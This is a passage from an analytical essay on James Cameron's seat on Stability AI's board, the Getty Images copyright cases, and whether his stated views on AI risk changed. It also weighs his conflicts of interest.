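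The rule would greatly benefit Stability AI. Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, has sued the company in Britain and the United States for training on its pictures. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped that claim during the British trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an illegal copy. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and holds only patterns learned from them.

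Getty did win a limited trade mark claim, since Stable Diffusion had produced some pictures bearing its watermark. The outcome only partly matches Cameron's rule that a company should answer for its output and not its training, because the judge did not approve the training. She wrote that Getty might be able to bring its claim in the country where the training happened, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. A lawyer quoted in PetaPixel's *Getty Images Mostly Loses its Legal Battle Against Stability AI* (2025) said the case left Britain "without a meaningful verdict" on the question of training. The judge's ruling on output also depended on the training data. According to Mondaq, she held Stability AI responsible for the watermarks, rather than the users who typed the prompts, because it controlled that data.

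Getty has permission to appeal on what counts as an "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026.

The American case does concern training. Getty accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty first sued in Delaware in February 2023 and moved the case to California in August 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) dismissed only one of Getty's seven claims, the one about false copyright information, and allowed Getty to amend it. Stability AI had not asked the judge to dismiss the main copyright claim, so that claim goes ahead, but the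 court has not yet ruled on its merits.

Other plaintiffs also object to the training. In August 2024, a group of artists won the right to pursue part of their case, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). In 2026, a car-photography company sued over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. If courts adopted Cameron's rule, the complaints about training would fail, leaving only those about particular outputs.

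In music, Stability AI already follows a stricter rule than the one Cameron proposes. The company said in August 2026 that it trained its latest music models, Stable Audio 3.0, entirely on licensed data.

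## Whether joining the board was a change of mind

When Cameron joined the board of Stability AI, some journalists concluded that he had changed his mind about AI. That could mean that he had changed a belief, for example by deciding that superintelligence was less dangerous than he had thought. He might also have kept his beliefs and changed only what he did, or talked more about the uses of AI because he now had a reason to and reporters kept asking. Only a changed belief would mean that he now thought his earlier warnings were mistaken.

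The table compares his positions on five subjects before and after his appointment on 24 September 2024.

| Subject | Before the appointment | After the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization of AI | July 2023: the "biggest danger" | October 2024: warns of robots with the authority to kill. August 2025: still sees a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" |
| Superintelligence | September 2023: could run a "techno dictatorship" | October 2024: "not so keen on AGI". August 2025: may be "the answer". November 2025: "we're not going to figure this out in time" |
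| AI-written scripts | July 2023: will never move an audience | April 2025: argues that artists, too, are models trained on what they have seen |
| AI imagery | Not a specific target of his warnings | September 2024: "the next wave". August 2025: filmmakers must "master it and control it" |
| AI actors | From 2009: bases the *Avatar* characters on real actors' performances | August and November 2025: "horrifying" |

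### What moved and what did not

Cameron's view of AI in weapons did not change. He warned CTV News about it in 2023 and repeated the warning to Rolling Stone after eleven months on the board. He raised a mild worry about AI in a Netflix series released six days before the announcement of his appointment, when he asked Bill Gates what would replace people's sense of purpose, though they must have filmed the conversation earlier. His video address to the Washington robotics summit on 23 October, 29 days after the announcement, was his fullest warning up to then. It covered machines that decide to kill and companies that own AGI.

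His remarks about superintelligence vary more. In the Rolling Stone interview he called it an existential threat, then said that maybe it was the answer. Gizmodo's *James Cameron Wants to Remind You That Generative AI Is a Threat* gives the rest of the remark: "I'm not predicting that, but it might be." He did not explain how a superintelligence would get rid of nuclear weapons or repair the climate. According to The A.V. Club, he also recalled in that interview that people in the 1930s had promoted nuclear energy as a way to feed the world, and that its first real use was to incinerate two cities. By November he was saying that people would not solve the problem of controlling AI in time.

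The hopeful remark is therefore a small change at most. Cameron had already said in December 2022 that AI could be great or could end the world, and he seems to lean one way or the other depending on the conversation. He told CNN in August 2025 that "the only way out is through", as quoted in Slashdot's *James Cameron Struggles With Real-World Horrors for 'Terminator 7'*. He meant that people should use their intelligence, curiosity and command of technology while understanding the "stark probabilities" they face, a view that lets someone work with AI and still be frightened of it.

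The clearest change is in Cameron's actions. In two years he joined the board of one AI company, invested in it and bought another. Chitwood reports that Lightstorm Vision acquired Outsyders to handle 3D productions from the shoot to the finished picture. Cameron's filmmaking plans may now depend on AI as well. In the Lethbridge Herald's *Excerpts from the AP's interview with James Cameron* (2025), he says that generative AI will transform the film business, and that whether it lets him make *Avatar* films faster would be "a big factor" in deciding to continue them.

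Cameron was not a simple convert to generative AI, since he also began to warn about it as he became more involved with it. According to Gizmodo, he told Screen Daily in 2025 that he could think of nothing "bigger and more important to us right now" than confronting it, and that the new tools could do great harm by replacing actors or synthesising dead ones. GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron says confronting generative AI is the most important issue* quotes him comparing Hollywood's situation to the Wild West.

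### How journalists read the appointment

Most of the articles describing a reversal appeared in April 2025, after Cameron talked to Andrew Bosworth about cutting the cost of films. A Fox News newsletter headline said he "flip-flops on AI", although the summary underneath said only that his stance had "evolved". The headline was based on his remark that Hollywood was "looking at it all wrong". He was talking about training data and copyright, so the remark has no bearing on whether AI might start a war.

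CinemaBlend's *'That's Not About Laying Off Half The Staff.'* said that Cameron had "pivoted", but only on the role of AI in filmmaking. It ended by citing the title card on *Fire and Ash* as a reason not to think he was cozying up to AI. Popverse described much the same position as cautious support for generative AI "except on his own movies".

The news agency BANG wrote that Cameron had joined the board after "softening his stance". BANG Premier's *James Cameron hopes AI could cut costs for films* contrasts his hopes for cheaper effects with two remarks from 2023. One is the warning about weapons, which is compatible with wanting cheaper effects. The other is better evidence of a softening, because it concerned generative AI. Cameron dismissed AI screenwriting, saying he would take AI seriously if it won an Oscar for best screenplay in twenty years. "You have to be human to write that,"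 he added, according to GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron has the final word on AI*. He has since compared artists to trained models, but that is far from endorsing AI screenwriting.

Within days of the appointment, Foley argued in *James Cameron joining Stability AI isn't the U-turn it's being painted as* that Cameron had not changed his mind. AI covers everything from defence to health care, Foley wrote, and Cameron's warnings had not been specifically about image and video software. Foley also thought it almost inevitable that a director who wants to be at the cutting edge would take an interest, "if only to maintain his reputation as an innovator". Foley's reading fits the dates best. As the second point implies, Cameron also had motives for joining that had nothing to do with AI safety.

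Roberts's criticism of Cameron in June 2026 didn't depend on Cameron having changed his mind. He pointed to the scene in *Terminator 2* in which Sarah Connor berates Miles Dyson, the engineer whose microprocessor will lead to Skynet, and said he wanted every head of an AI company to watch it on repeat. Dyson is a decent man who doesn't know what his work will become. If the scene has a lesson for Cameron, it is that good intentions and a harmless-looking product are a poor defence. That charge is harder to answer than inconsistency, because Cameron could be making Dyson's mistake even if his views have never changed.

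### Cameron's own account

In the October 2024 address, Cameron described himself as "bullish on AI" but "not so keen on AGI". He made a similar distinction in a November 2025 interview with ComicBook.com, quoted by GamesRadar+, saying that he was "not negative about generative AI" and that "the existential threat from big AI" worried him more. He uses "big AI" to mean the heavily funded effort to build very powerful general systems. He thought Hollywood would sort out its own problems with generative AI, but that "we can only find our way through it as artists if we exist."

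Together with his reasons for joining the board, these remarks amount to an argument:

1. Tools that make images are a different thing from very powerful general systems.
2. The dangers he fears come from the general systems.
3. An artist on the board of a company that makes image tools can learn how they develop and help to steer them.
4. Therefore he can warn about AI and sit on the board without contradicting himself.

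The argument would work if its first three claims were true, and each of them is at least partly true.

### Whether image tools are separate from Big AI

Stable Diffusion is a different kind of product from the AI in Cameron's Terminator warnings. It makes a picture and then stops, and it cannot plan, fire a missile or break into a server. Tom's Hardware's *Avatar and Terminator director joins Stability AI board* drew the same distinction when Cameron was appointed, saying that generative AI posed no immediate threat to humanity, though it might put artists out of work.

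The research and the people overlap much more. The first version of Stable Diffusion used a component trained by OpenAI to interpret users' descriptions, and Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, is built around a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Several researchers who created Stable Diffusion left that year to found Black Forest Labs, and Elon Musk's company xAI soon put their image model into its chatbot, Grok. General chatbots are also generative AI, and their makers work for armed forces. BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* cites OpenAI's December 2024 partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to help American forces detect and respond to hostile drones.

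Two of the investors that Stability AI lists, Eric Schmidt and Lightspeed Venture Partners, have also backed Anthropic. Another is the investment arm of AMD, which makes chips for training and running large models.

Cameron could reply that programs can use the same method without posing the same danger. Many harmless programs use the same kind of neural network as a chatbot. Stability AI has raised only $232 million under its present management, far less than the "billions and billions being thrown at" superintelligence that he complains about. If the company closed tomorrow, the race to build AGI would go on as before. This is a good answer to the charge that he is helping to build Skynet, and it separates him from Dyson, whose chip was essential to Skynet.

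The claim that the dangers come from general systems has a different weakness. It leaves out half of what Cameron warns about, because autonomous drones and targeting software don't need anything like AGI. He would do better to say that Stability AI makes neither weapons nor general systems. This is true, since its products are for music, games and entertainment, and it addresses both of his main fears.

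By Cameron's own account, image tools also play a small part in the danger. SuperHeroHype's *James Cameron Reveals if Avatar 2 or 3 Used AI* quotes more of the ComicBook.com interview, in which he repeats that people can't agree on what is good for them and adds that disinformation makes agreement even less likely. Software that makes convincing photographs of things that never happened is useful for disinformation, and people have downloaded Stable Diffusion models more than 350 million times. Cameron could fairly reply that people spread disinformation before AI and that most users only want pictures. Stability AI has also turned towards professional customers since he joined, although it can't recall the copies people already have.

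### Whether he has influenced the company

Cameron has good evidence for the modest part of his third claim, that a board member can learn from the role. Board members see plans that outsiders do not, and he told Screen Daily that he wanted to master the technology for himself and then use his own judgment about applying it to his art.

There is much less evidence that he influences the company's decisions. A 2024 Tom's Hardware article suggested he might influence how generative AI developed. Nearly two years later, Stability AI's funding announcement names him as a director and an investor but does not credit him with any decisions. The company did move towards tools for particular stages of production and music models trained on licensed data, which he would probably like, but other people had at least as much reason to push for these changes. Akkaraju came from visual effects, and record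 companies are unlikely to invest in a firm that trains on their songs without paying.

Boards meet in private, so Cameron may have argued for these changes or stopped worse ones without outsiders knowing. His benefit to the company is easier to see. Akkaraju said in the announcement that the company's investors provide "not only capital, but expertise, credibility, and direct connection to artists". As the director of *The Terminator*, Cameron lends an AI company credibility by being on its board, even if he never changes its decisions.

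### Money and independence

Cameron's 2023 warning that companies teach their AI greed seems to apply to his own investment, since Stability AI also hopes to make money and win customers. His best defence is that an AI's greed matters only if the AI can act on it, and a picture generator cannot pursue profit as a general system that runs a business might. But the people who run an AI company can act on greed whatever it makes, for instance by copying photographs without permission, as Getty Images accuses Stability AI of doing.

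The conflict of interest is a separate objection, because someone with a financial stake can be consistent and still biased. The A.V. Club suggested that Cameron's seat on Stability AI's board is probably why he is not negative about generative AI. His contrast between creative tools and Big AI also suits the company. Thomas Laffont of the investment firm Coatue, who joined the board in August 2026, used almost the same contrast to promote Stability AI: "While others are building generalized AI, Stability AI is building creative tools."

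In Cameron's favour, he was already warning in 2017, seven years before he joined the board, about AI in weapons and about companies with the money to build superintelligence. He also condemns AI-generated actors, although a company that sells AI to film studios might well profit from them. His stake in the company therefore gives little reason to distrust him on those subjects.

Eric Schmidt's ties to both Stability AI and the host of Cameron's October 2024 address, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), raise a further question about Cameron's independence. Schmidt launched and headed SCSP, according to its *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), and SCSP lists him as its chair. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invested in Stability AI four months before the address and again in 2026. He was therefore already a shareholder when Cameron,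 who had just joined the company's board, delivered his strongest attack on technology companies to SCSP.

This connection may explain the invitation, though the two men had also appeared on the same CNN programme a year earlier. It does not show that Schmidt influenced the speech. Cameron attacked the business of collecting personal data, on which Google's advertising depends, and he would be unlikely to do that if he were trying to please Schmidt. The host's purpose is a better reason for caution, because an audience that wants the United States to lead in AI may hear Cameron's warning about rivals arming AGI within minutes of each other as a reason for America to build it first. SCSP was still promoting that part of the address in June 2026.

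Cameron's stake matters most when he discusses rules for generative AI. The copyright rule he proposes would help Stability AI in court. He also told Ferguson and Freri that the technology needs "massive guardrails" but that Hollywood should build them itself, because government regulation would be "too much of a blunt instrument". A year earlier he had compared technology companies that decide what is good for people to a fox guarding a henhouse. He could answer that much less is at risk in Hollywood, where actors and writers can strike if the studios go too far. Effects artists have less protection because many have no union.
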